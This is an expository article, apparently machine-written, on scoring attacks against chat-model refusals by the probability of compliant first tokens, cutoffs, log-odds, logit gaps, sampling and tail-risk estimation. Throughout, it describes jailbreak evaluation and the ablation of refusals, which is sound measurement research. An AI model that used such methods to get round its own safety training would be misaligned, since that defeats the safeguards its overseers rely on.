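# Measuring refusal bypass by the probability of a compliant first token, and the choice of a 0.5 cutoff

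## What can it mean for an attack on a model's refusals to succeed?

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, and many safety researchers try to get past those refusals and count how often they succeed. The count depends on what they accept as success. In most studies, the model writes a reply and a person or program labels it. The first-token criterion takes much less work because it needs no written reply. It adds up the probabilities the model gives to compliant openings such as "Sure" or "Here" (the compliance mass) and counts the attack as a success if the total reaches a set cutoff, such as 0.5. Whether this is a sensible measure depends on how models produce text and on what the researcher wants to know.

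### How a model arrives at the first word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

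Here $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the full set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" get logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

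To write text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, computes a new distribution and repeats. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so it would choose "all" every time. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" would come up on 44% of draws and "that" on 8%. The software can also divide the logits by a setting called temperature before the softmax. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally probable. The probability of "all" is therefore below a 0.5 cutoff at the ordinary temperature of 1 and above it at a temperature of 0.5, although the model is the same.

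For chat models, the software wraps the user's message in a template that ends with a marker opening the model's turn. The next-token distribution at that point is the distribution over the first token of the reply. The first-token criterion uses this distribution and ignores the rest of the reply.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

Refusals tend to start in the same few ways, which makes it plausible to detect one from a single token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that 87 of the 91 refusals that one model gave to harmful prompts under greedy decoding opened with the words "I'm sorry, but I". For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that "I can't" accounted for about 88% of refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 prompts. Replies to harmless requests start in more varied ways. In a demonstration in *SDialog*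 (2025), the most likely first token across a set of harmless requests was "Here", with an average probability of only 0.26.

A jailbreak is an attack that aims to get the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe it as a change either to the prompt or to the way the system runs, such as its temperature. A judge then labels each reply as a success or a failure. The judge may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier, a second model with written instructions, or a person. Over $n$ test prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share on which the attack counts as successful:

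$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the attack succeeds on prompt $i$ under the stated criterion and 0 if it does not.

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the rate counts the attacker's goals rather than separate attempts. A study can therefore raise it by allowing more attempts per prompt and accepting one hit as enough. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that if each attempt works with probability 1%, at least one of 90 independent attempts works with probability $1 - 0.99^{90}$, or about 60%, even though the attack is no better than before. An ASR means little unless the researcher states how many attempts each prompt got and what counted as a success.

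### Four outcomes that people call success

At least four different things can stand behind $s_i = 1$, roughly in order of strictness:

1. A non-refusing opening: the reply does not begin with a refusal.
2. A refusal-free reply: there is no refusal anywhere in it, from the first word to the last.
3. A carried-out request: the reply does what the prompt asked.
4. Useful harmful content: what the reply provides is accurate, and would help someone who meant to do the harm.

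A harmless invented example shows how much these differ. Suppose a model has learned to refuse requests for bread recipes, and an attack draws out the reply "Sure, I'd love to help you bake. Thinking it over, though, I'm sorry, but I can't share a recipe." The reply has a non-refusing opening but fails on everything else, because it goes on to refuse, contains no recipe and gives a baker nothing to use. Without its second sentence, the reply would be refusal-free but would still contain no recipe. If it then included a recipe that left out the flour, the model would arguably have carried out the request, but a baker couldn't make bread from the recipe.

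Real replies can also avoid refusing without providing what was asked for. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked a version of Llama 3 whose refusals they had disabled for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. The reply opened with "I'm happy to help!" and then explained that the Earth is round. A similarly altered Gemma model, asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, gave instructions using baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. Neither reply contained any of the study's listed refusal phrases, and a safety classifier labelled neither as harmful.

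The gap can account for nearly all of a reported result. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests each. One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under a keyword rule that only checks for the absence of refusal phrases, but in 4 of 150 (2.7%) under a prompted model that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Of the 50 final replies the researchers read from one of the three models, 31 only translated the request back into English without answering it. The replies had no human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true rate either, but those 31 are hard to count as successes in any interesting sense.

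Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, treat this as the main fault of earlier evaluations. They argue that a reply helps an attacker only if the model is both willing to answer and able to answer well, and that a test for refusals measures only willingness. They also found that attacks which get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable, which would explain why replies without refusals are so often empty. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, are stricter and count an attack as successful only when the model understands the harmful question and answers it completely, as it would a harmless one.

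The order of the four outcomes is only rough, because a reply can fail an easy test and pass a harder one. Arditi and colleagues print a reply that begins "As an AI language model, I cannot provide" and then gives an outline of what the prompt asked for. The same safety classifier marked it as harmful. The first-token criterion would probably count this attack as a failure because the reply opens with a refusal, and it would wrongly count the bread reply that opens with "Sure" as a success. Because the criterion can err in both directions, its success rates don't simply overstate those from stricter tests.

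### What each kind of test observes

The first-token criterion measures how probable a compliant opening is. It is computed before the model generates a reply, so it doesn't measure whether the reply opens without a refusal, or anything that comes after the opening.

Judges of written replies test for different outcomes, and some check only how the reply begins. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, recounts that early jailbreak studies often counted a reply as a success if it did not begin with a stock refusal phrase. Mu calls this method inexpensive and fully reproducible but a weak proxy for compliance. Other keyword rules search the whole reply for signs of refusal. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) requires that a reply contain none of 30 phrases and be at least ten characters long. Trained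 classifiers and prompted models mostly assess whether the model carried out the request, or whether the content is harmful or useful, but they have no agreed target. Huang and colleagues list seven well-known jailbreak studies whose criteria include the absence of a rejection, a direct answer to the prompt, harmfulness, and a breach of a particular company's safety policy.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the success criterion, which is what the researcher would ideally want to know about a reply, from the judge used to approximate it, often poorly. They add that a criterion can be perfectly precise and still useless, such as one that defines bad behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus". The first-token criterion is about as precise as a measure can be, but its value depends entirely on how closely the opening of a reply correlates with the outcome the researcher cares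 about.

For some purposes, the probability of a compliant first token can be close to what a researcher wants to measure. A researcher studying what inside a model produces refusals is asking about willingness, so it mostly doesn't matter whether the model could then have written a competent answer. But a claim that an attack makes a model dangerous requires evidence of useful harmful content, and a first-token probability is far from sufficient evidence of that.

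### Why researchers want a cheap measure anyway

Arditi and colleagues say outright that the most accurate way to tell whether a model refuses is to generate a full completion (the whole reply) by greedy decoding and then assess the text. They use first-token probabilities as a substitute because this is expensive with large models and many prompts. A forward pass is one run of the model's computation from input text to next-token distribution, and the first token needs exactly one. A completion needs one for each token, up to the limit of 512 that these researchers set. Take an invented case in which someone wants to compare 400 variants of a model on 32 prompts. First-token probabilities require 12,800 forward passes. Completions could run to 12,800 × 512, or about 6.6 million tokens, and a judge would still have to label them all. (The saving in time is smaller than 512-fold, because software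 reuses its work on the prompt when it generates later tokens.)

The measure is best suited to searches that must score many candidates. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) search for the smallest set of changes inside a model that restores a refusal. They write that they would ideally compare entire replies, but they compare first-token distributions instead, which they call a "cheap proxy that empirically works well". Reading the probabilities also requires no separate judge, though someone still has to choose the list of tokens. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) raises this drawback against measures that add up the probabilities of refusal tokens.

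The probability of a compliant first token also registers changes too small to alter the reply, because it is continuous, while a judge of one completion usually returns a yes or a no. If an attack raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.30, greedy decoding may well produce the same refusal as before, and a keyword rule would record no effect. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024), which uses the probability of a refusing first token to detect toxic prompts, similarly reports that this probability can be quite low and still differ enormously between toxic and harmless prompts. Applying a cutoff discards this information, which is a reason to keep the underlying values.

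The measure also avoids the randomness of sampled replies. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without an attack and got a success rate of 0% under their keyword rule. When they sampled 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, every request got at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase, and the rate rose to 100%. Some of those replies were incoherent or irrelevant, but the verdict on a request still depended on which reply was judged. A first-token probability involves no sampling, so the same model, prompt and settings should give the same number each time.

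They do so only up to numerical error. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and on graphics processors the order of operations, and with it the rounding, can change with whatever else is running. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this is enough to make even greedy decoding produce different text across processor types and batch sizes, and that higher-precision arithmetic reduces the problem considerably. Rounding errors can change any of the hundreds of tokens in a completion, and everything after that token, whereas a first-token test is exposed to them at only one position. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the variation in token probabilities on four models and found it significant for values between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. A cutoff of 0.5 lies in the middle of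 the noisy range, so a prompt with a compliance mass almost exactly at the cutoff could get a different verdict on another machine, while one at 0.02 or 0.98 should get the same verdict on every run.

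## How is the first-token criterion computed?

Before computing anything, a researcher has to choose a cutoff and a compliant set, which is the list of first tokens that count as opening a compliant reply. Write $p(t \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives token $t$ at the first position of its reply to test prompt $x$, with the attack in place. The compliance mass is the total over the compliant set $C$:

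$$P_C(x) = \sum_{t \in C} p(t \mid x)$$

The attack succeeds on $x$ if $P_C(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the cutoff. Over $n$ prompts, the attack success rate is the share that reach it:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[P_C(x_i) \ge \tau\right]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if four prompts had compliance masses of 0.91, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.03, two would reach 0.5, so ASR(0.5) would be 50%. The prompts at 0.48 and 0.03 would both contribute 0.

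### From prompt to verdict

For each prompt, the computation has four steps:

1. Put the prompt into the model's chat template, up to and including the marker that opens the model's turn.
2. Run one forward pass and apply the softmax to the logits at the last position.
3. Add up the probabilities of the tokens in the compliant set.
4. Compare the total with the cutoff.

The template is easy to get wrong. Arditi and colleagues print the templates they used for five model families. The Qwen, Yi and Gemma templates have one line break after the marker that opens the model's turn, and the Llama-3 template has two. If the software omits them, the model's most probable next token may well be the missing line break. The compliance mass would then be near zero, whatever the model was about to reply.

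Many templates also include a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message, which can greatly change the measured success rate. Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals in a version of Llama-2 7B and measured a success rate of 22.6% with the default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Across twelve different system prompts, the rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. For a similarly altered Qwen 7B, the same twelve prompts gave an average of 76.7% and a standard deviation of 5.9 points. These rates come from a classifier that read whole completions, but the first-token distribution also depends on the system prompt, so a first-token rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which prompt was used.

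### A family of scores

A cutoff of 0.5 on the compliance mass isn't an established convention. It is one member of a family of scores that researchers read off the first-token distribution, and none of the studies discussed below states that exact rule. The nearest match is in Arditi and colleagues' work, and it starts from the refusal side. For each model they list the tokens most likely to open its refusals (the refusal set, $R$), add up their probabilities to get a refusal mass $P_R$, and take the log-odds:

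$$\mathrm{logit}(P_R) = \ln\frac{P_R}{1-P_R}$$

The log-odds are 0 when the refusal mass is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Arditi and colleagues removed harmful prompts with negative log-odds and harmless prompts with positive log-odds from their test and validation sets. They therefore used a 0.5 cutoff on the refusal mass to filter their data, but judged completions for their main results. If someone then scores attacks on the same model using the filtered harmful prompts, the same refusal set and a 0.5 cutoff, and counts every token outside that set as compliant, the success rate without any attack is zero by construction, apart from exact ties.

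Log-odds spread out probabilities that are close to 0 or 1. A refusal mass of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, and one of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9. After Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals in 13 models, the average log-odds on 32 harmful prompts ranged from −4.2 for Qwen 72B to −14.4 for Gemma 2B. A single prompt with log-odds of −4.2 has a refusal mass of about 0.014, and one with log-odds of −14.4 has a refusal mass of about 0.0000005, but a cutoff of 0.5 classifies both the same way.

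However, an average of log-odds can't replace a success rate, because a few extreme prompts can dominate it. If nine of ten prompts had log-odds of −1 and the tenth had log-odds of 12, the average would be 0.3, which is on the refusing side of zero, even though nine of the prompts would have a refusal mass of only 0.27.

In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) still use the same formula, applying it to models that take both images and text, which they adjust to refuse questions outside chosen school subjects. They compare refusal tokens such as "Sorry" and "I" with all other tokens at the first position. They measure refusal rates using human labels and a prompted model, and also compute the log-odds, without a cutoff, to detect smaller shifts.

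The simplest version uses a single token. *SDialog*, a software toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, computes the log-odds of "I" alone for Llama-3 8B. This is close to what Arditi and colleagues do, since their refusal set has only one token for four of the five model families. The set for Qwen has two, "I" (as in "I'm sorry") and "As" (as in "As an AI").

A researcher can count as compliant either a short list of affirmative openings ("Sure", "Here", "Certainly") or everything outside the refusal set. Compliant replies that open differently score low under the short list, while the broad set counts anything that isn't a known refusal as compliant, including gibberish.

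Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, compare only the strongest token on each side. They take the highest logit among listed refusal tokens and subtract the highest logit among listed affirmative tokens. The softmax divides every term by the same total, so the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\Delta = \max_{t \in R} u_t - \max_{t \in C} u_t = \ln\frac{\max_{t \in R}\, p(t \mid x)}{\max_{t \in C}\, p(t \mid x)}$$

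An attack closes the gap when $\Delta$ falls to 0 or below, which means the top affirmative token is at least as probable as the top refusal token. Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful prompts, before and after the training that turns a base model into a chat model. The median rose from −3.8 to 1.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 0.8 to 12.7 for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 2.4 to 14.8 for gemma-2-2b. At a gap of 1.5 the top refusal token is 4.5 times as probable as the top affirmative one, and at 12.7 it is over 300,000 times as probable. The median favors refusal in all three chat models, but an attack has a much smaller gap to close on Qwen than on the other two.

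One advantage of the gap is that temperature can't change its sign, because dividing all logits by the same positive number preserves their order. Its weakness is that it ignores how many tokens share the probability on each side. In another invented example, "I" has a probability of 0.40 and ten different compliant openings have 0.06 each. The gap is then 1.9, which indicates a refusal, even though the compliance mass is 0.60.

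Other researchers look past the first token. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, add up the probabilities of whole refusal phrases from a fixed list, which runs from short openings such as "I apologize" to long explanations. The probability of a phrase $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of each token's probability given those before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{T} p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

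Partway through Qwen2.5-1.5B's training to refuse harmful requests, this score reached about 10% on an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms. The usual reply would still look normal, so a test of one greedy completion would probably have missed the tendency that the score detected.

Scoring a phrase takes more compute than scoring a single token. If the list contains both a phrase and a longer phrase that begins with it, summing their probabilities counts the longer one twice. Long phrases also get low probabilities even when a refusal is nearly certain, since ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.35. A cutoff of 0.5 on phrase probabilities is therefore a different test from a cutoff of 0.5 on first tokens.

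Two further variants do without lists of openings. Kumar and Ahuja start with a harmful prompt that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers, and measure how far apart the two first-token distributions are. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, p_j) = \sum_t p_o(t)\ln\frac{p_o(t)}{p_j(t)}$$

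Here $p_o$ is for the refused prompt and $p_j$ is for the jailbroken one. This measure was chosen to avoid focusing on particular tokens, but it requires a refused version of every prompt, and it can be large when the model has only switched from "I'm sorry" to "Sorry". It also has no natural equivalent of a 0.5 cutoff.

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) describes a less direct method. The researchers embed the request in a template that asks the model whether it would comply or refuse, and read the probabilities of the two answer tokens, 0 and 1. They ask twice, with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped, and average the results in case the model favours one digit. They warn that nobody has validated that this method reflects the model's actual refusal probability.

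### When log-odds of zero match a cutoff of 0.5

The refusal-side and compliance-side scores agree perfectly if every token in the vocabulary belongs either to the compliant set or to the refusal set, because then $P_C = 1 - P_R$. In that case, $P_C \ge \tau$ is the same test as $\mathrm{logit}(P_R) \le \ln\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$, and a compliance cutoff of 0.5 corresponds to refusal log-odds of zero.

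With short lists on both sides, some tokens belong to neither. Li and Liu keep a separate list of neutral tokens, for example, which they collected from replies to neutral questions. Call the probability of all such tokens $P_A$, for ambiguous. The three masses add up to 1, so log-odds of zero now correspond to

$$P_C = 0.5 - P_A$$

If the ambiguous tokens have a total probability of 0.12, the refusal log-odds reach zero when the compliance mass is 0.38. Every prompt with a compliance mass between 0.38 and 0.5 would then count as a success under the refusal log-odds cutoff but a failure under the 0.5 compliance cutoff.

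If the two lists don't overlap, a compliance mass of at least 0.5 means the refusal mass is at most 0.5. Any success under the short compliant list is therefore also a success when everything outside the refusal set counts as compliant. On the same prompts, the broader definition can never give a lower attack success rate, and the gap between the two rates depends on how many prompts fall into the band. Reporting $P_A$ alongside the rate would show readers how large that gap could be.

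### One distribution, two verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Suppose a model's first-token probabilities after an attack are "I" 0.40, "Here" 0.25, "Sure" 0.10, "To" 0.08, a formatting mark 0.07, "Sorry" 0.05, and all other tokens 0.05. The refusal set contains "I" and "Sorry".

| Score | Value | Verdict on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Sure" alone | 0.10 | Failure (below 0.5) |
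| Probability of "Here", "Sure" and "To" | 0.43 | Failure (below 0.5) |
| Probability of everything except "I" and "Sorry" | 0.55 | Success (at least 0.5) |
| Log-odds of "I" and "Sorry" | −0.20 | Success (below 0) |
| Gap between the top refusal and top affirmative tokens | 0.47 | Failure (above 0) |

Every row uses the same model and prompt. The second and third rows differ because of the 0.12 probability on the formatting mark and the other tokens. The gap falls on the refusing side because it compares only "I" at 0.40 with "Here" at 0.25.

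Adding the formatting mark to the compliant list brings the compliance mass to exactly 0.50. This counts as a success only if the rule is "at least 0.5" rather than "more than 0.5", and rounding error could change the result. Adding the mark is reasonable because when Arditi and colleagues' altered Llama-3 8B complied with a request for a defamatory article, its reply opened with the asterisks that start a bold heading.

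A phrase-based score would also require knowing what the model tends to write after "I". If 60% of those continuations are refusals and the rest are offers of help, refusals that open with "I" have a probability of 0.24. Adding the probability of "Sorry" gives 0.29, well below the 0.45 from the first-token refusal set.

### The trouble with building lists

Refusal openings are much easier to list than compliant ones. In the *SDialog* demonstration with Llama-3 8B, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, compared with 0.26 for "Here" on harmless ones.

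These averages show that, for this model, a one-word refusal list works far better than a one-word compliant list. The probability of "Here" averages 0.26 on harmless requests, so it can reach 0.5 on at most 52% of them, because a larger share would push the average higher. A rule that accepted only "Here" would thus count at least 48% of harmless requests as failures to comply. By the same reasoning, the probability of everything except "I" averages 0.05 on harmful requests, so it can reach 0.5 on at most 10% of them.

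Longer lists of compliant tokens help, but no list can be complete, because a direct answer can open with almost any word. In one of SDialog's examples, the reply to a question about the capital of France begins with "The". "The" isn't an obvious affirmative token, and adding it would also count refusals such as "The request asks for something I can't provide" as compliant.

The word "I" causes the opposite problem because it can open both a refusal ("I can't help with that") and a compliant reply ("I'd be glad to help"). It is the only refusal token that Arditi and colleagues list for Llama-3, yet it also opens their altered model's flat-Earth reply, "I'm happy to help!" This hardly matters for harmful prompts without an attack, since nearly every "I" leads to a refusal. But an attack could turn "I can't" into "I can" without changing the probability of "I", and the score would not reflect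 the change.

Leaving out "I" also has a drawback, because the list then misses some refusals. Li and Liu fixed their refusal list in advance and then checked how often the model's most probable first token was on it. Across three small models, it was on the list for 92.1% to 98.8% of 520 harmful prompts. Most of the remaining replies had longer preambles such as "I'm sorry, but", which Li and Liu treat as outside their framework. Arditi and colleagues' list for Qwen covers these openings. Measuring how well either list predicts the full reply requires completions.

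Lists of token numbers also don't transfer between model families, because each family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The token for "I" is number 40 in Arditi and colleagues' lists for Qwen and Llama-3, but number 306 in their list for Llama-2. A researcher who copies token numbers from one model to another could add the probabilities of unrelated words. Many tokenizers also have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, or with and without a capital letter, and may split a longer word such as "Certainly" into pieces. Even a correct list of words can therefore miss the probability of a variant spelling.

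### Refusals in other languages

English token lists fail when the model replies in another language. If a model refuses in Swahili, its first token is probably on neither the compliant list nor the refusal list. The compliance mass for "Sure" and "Here" is then close to zero, so the short compliant list correctly gives a failure, but it would also give a failure if the model had complied in Swahili. The refusal mass is close to zero too, so counting everything outside the refusal list as compliant gives a success in both cases. The first method would report an attack success rate near 0% and the second a rate near 100%, whether the model refused or complied.

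Some researchers avoid the lists by measuring refusal inside the model. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, did this for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They recorded the vector of numbers that represents the last token of each prompt at a given layer of the model. Subtracting the average vector for safe English prompts from the average for harmful ones gives an English refusal direction, $r_{en}$. The same subtraction in another language gives $r_\ell$, and their main score is the share of the English direction that $r_\ell$ recovers:

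$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

A score of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language shift the model along the English direction as far as English ones do. A score of zero means no shift in that direction, and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction. With literal translations, eleven of the twelve pairings of a language with Mistral, Llama or Qwen2.5 scored between −7.4% and 8.6%, while Swahili in Llama scored 27.3%. Rewording the prompts to suit the local culture changed most of these scores only slightly.

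This score doesn't depend on how a refusal opens, but it is weaker evidence about behaviour than a first-token score, because Oppong and colleagues analysed internal vectors rather than replies. A low score doesn't establish that the model complied, since the model might refuse in Hausa by some route that the English direction doesn't capture. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a refusal measure built on English prompts works in other languages. To compute a first-token rate in Hausa, a researcher would have to collect the model's refusals and compliant replies in Hausa and build the refusal and compliance lists from their first tokens.

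## What does a cutoff of 0.5 imply, and what could justify it?

Software that turns a probability into a yes or a no often uses a cutoff of 0.5 by default. The machine-learning library scikit-learn does, although its *Post-hoc tuning the cut-off point of decision function* warns that this may not be the best choice for the task. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction* compares estimating a probability to asking how likely rain is, and acting on it to deciding whether to take an umbrella. The compliance mass corresponds to the chance of rain and the cutoff to the rule for taking an umbrella, so a good cutoff depends on what the researcher will use the verdict for.

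### A compliant opening that is more likely than not

The simplest argument for 0.5 assumes that the software samples the first token at temperature 1 from the full distribution. The compliance mass then equals the probability that the first token comes from the compliant set, so a mass of at least 0.5 means a compliant opening is at least as likely as not.

Chat models often run under other conditions. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) lists the default settings it used for eight open models. Only Gemma 3 has a temperature of 1, and the others range from 0.6 to 0.9. All eight also use top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set value, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The set value ranges from 0.6 to 0.95 for these models.

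An invented case shows how these settings affect the verdict. Suppose one refusal token has a probability of 0.45 and five compliant tokens have 0.11 each. The compliance mass is 0.55, a success at a cutoff of 0.5. Changing the temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring them:

$$P_C = \frac{5 \times 0.11^2}{0.45^2 + 5 \times 0.11^2} = \frac{0.0605}{0.263} \approx 0.23$$

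| Temperature | Compliance mass | Verdict at a cutoff of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | Success |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | Failure |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | Failure |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | Failure |

The verdict changes at a temperature of about 0.88, and top-p sampling can change it too. With a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, the software keeps the refusal token and four of the five compliant ones, so the compliance mass becomes 0.44/0.89, or 0.494, just below the cutoff.

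A researcher can avoid this problem by computing the compliance mass after applying the temperature and top-p value that the model will run with, but the result then holds only for those settings. For 30 of the 128 prompts they tested on Llama 3.1 8B, Lin and colleagues found harmful replies only under non-default decoding settings.

### What greedy decoding would produce

Many jailbreak evaluations use greedy decoding, so a researcher might want the first-token verdict to match the greedy reply. If a single token has a probability above 0.5, greedy decoding picks it, because all the other tokens together have a probability below 0.5.

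This argument fails when the probability is summed over a set of tokens. In the invented case, the five compliant tokens have a total probability of 0.55 but only 0.11 each, so greedy decoding picks the refusal token, which has 0.45. The first-token criterion would count a success on a prompt that the model refuses every time under greedy decoding.

A higher cutoff would guarantee a match. If the compliant set has $m$ tokens, the most probable of them has a probability of at least $P_C/m$, and no token outside the set can have more than $1 - P_C$. Greedy decoding therefore has to choose a compliant token whenever

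$$\frac{P_C}{m} > 1 - P_C, \quad \text{or} \quad P_C > \frac{m}{m+1}$$

This gives a cutoff of 0.5 for one compliant token, 0.83 for five, and 0.95 for twenty. These cutoffs are very cautious because they allow for the worst case, in which the compliant tokens split their probability evenly and a single refusal token has all the rest.

A 0.5 cutoff can also make the opposite error and miss a compliant opening. If "Here" has a probability of 0.30 and seven refusal tokens have 0.10 each, greedy decoding picks "Here" although the total probability of compliant tokens is only 0.30. Refusals tend to concentrate on one or two openings while compliant replies start in many ways, so I expect the cutoff to overstate compliant openings under greedy decoding more often than it understates them.

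A researcher who cares only about greedy decoding can skip the cutoff and check whether the most probable first token is compliant. Li and Liu's logit gap measures something close to this.

Greedy decoding can miss many of the prompts that could draw a harmful reply. Lin and colleagues took jailbreak prompts written for Qwen 3 and found that 13.28% produced a harmful reply under greedy decoding. When they searched other replies the model could give to the same prompts, they found harmful ones for 46.88%.

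### When the attacker can try again

As with whole replies, extra attempts raise the chance of at least one compliant opening. If each draw has probability $p$ of producing one, the chance over $k$ independent draws is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 20$, this is about 0.88. The prompt still fails at a cutoff of 0.5.

The formula also shows which cutoff would suit a given number of attempts. A compliant opening is at least as likely as not over $k$ draws when

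$$p \ge 1 - 0.5^{1/k}$$

If a bypass counts as successful when an attacker is more likely than not to get at least one compliant first token, the cutoff is 0.5 for one draw, 0.034 for 20 draws, and 0.007 for 100 draws. Even by this lenient standard, a cutoff of 0.5 is about 15 times too high for a defender who expects attackers to try 20 times.

$p$ has to come from the distribution the software actually samples from. If one refusal token has probability 0.92 and top-p is 0.9, the software discards every other token, so repeated sampling will never produce a compliant opening.

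Prompts also differ, so a researcher can't put the average probability for a whole test set into the formula. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, write the correct rate as

$$1 - \mathbb{E}[P^k]$$

where $P$ is the probability that a reply is safe, which varies from prompt to prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. Take two invented sets of ten prompts, both with an average success probability of 0.1. If every prompt in the first set has a probability of 0.1, the expected rate after 20 draws is 88%. If one prompt in the second set always succeeds and nine never do, the rate stays at 10% however often the attacker tries.

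For compliant openings, first-token probabilities give this rate directly, without any sampling or cutoff:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - \left(1 - P_C(x_i)\right)^k\right]$$

For the four prompts in the earlier example, with compliance masses of 0.91, 0.62, 0.48 and 0.03, the result is 51% for one draw and 86% for 20. ASR(0.5) is 50% in both cases because it does not depend on the number of draws.

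### Estimating rare failures in whole replies

Defenders care more about harmful replies than compliant openings, and measuring rare harmful replies takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful questions to five models without a jailbreak. They compared one greedy reply per question with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1. A trained judge labeled the replies.

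| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy reply | Questions with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could account for part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of questions. Olmo's figure of 17.9% suggests that the judge errs less often than this, at least on Olmo's replies, but its error rate may differ on the other models' replies.

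The choice of judge matters in smaller samples too. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled Llama 2 repeatedly, they measured a success rate of 100% with their keyword rule but 50% with their prompted model. That 50% is still far above the 0% they measured with the prompted model for single replies.

Drawing 10,000 replies per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that complies more often, and then correct for the alteration by weighting each reply:

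$$\hat{Q}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{\tilde{p}(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is a sampled reply, $p$ is its probability under the original model, $\tilde{p}$ is its probability under the altered one, and $h$ is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. A harmful reply that is 1,000 times as probable under the altered model gets a weight of 0.001. The method produces estimates that match those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimates.

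Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a question without adversarial intent can change its probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They estimated that Phi-4's probability of replying harmfully to one question was about one in a million, but 0.19 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A defender therefore can't infer from one prompt's low score that similar prompts are safe.

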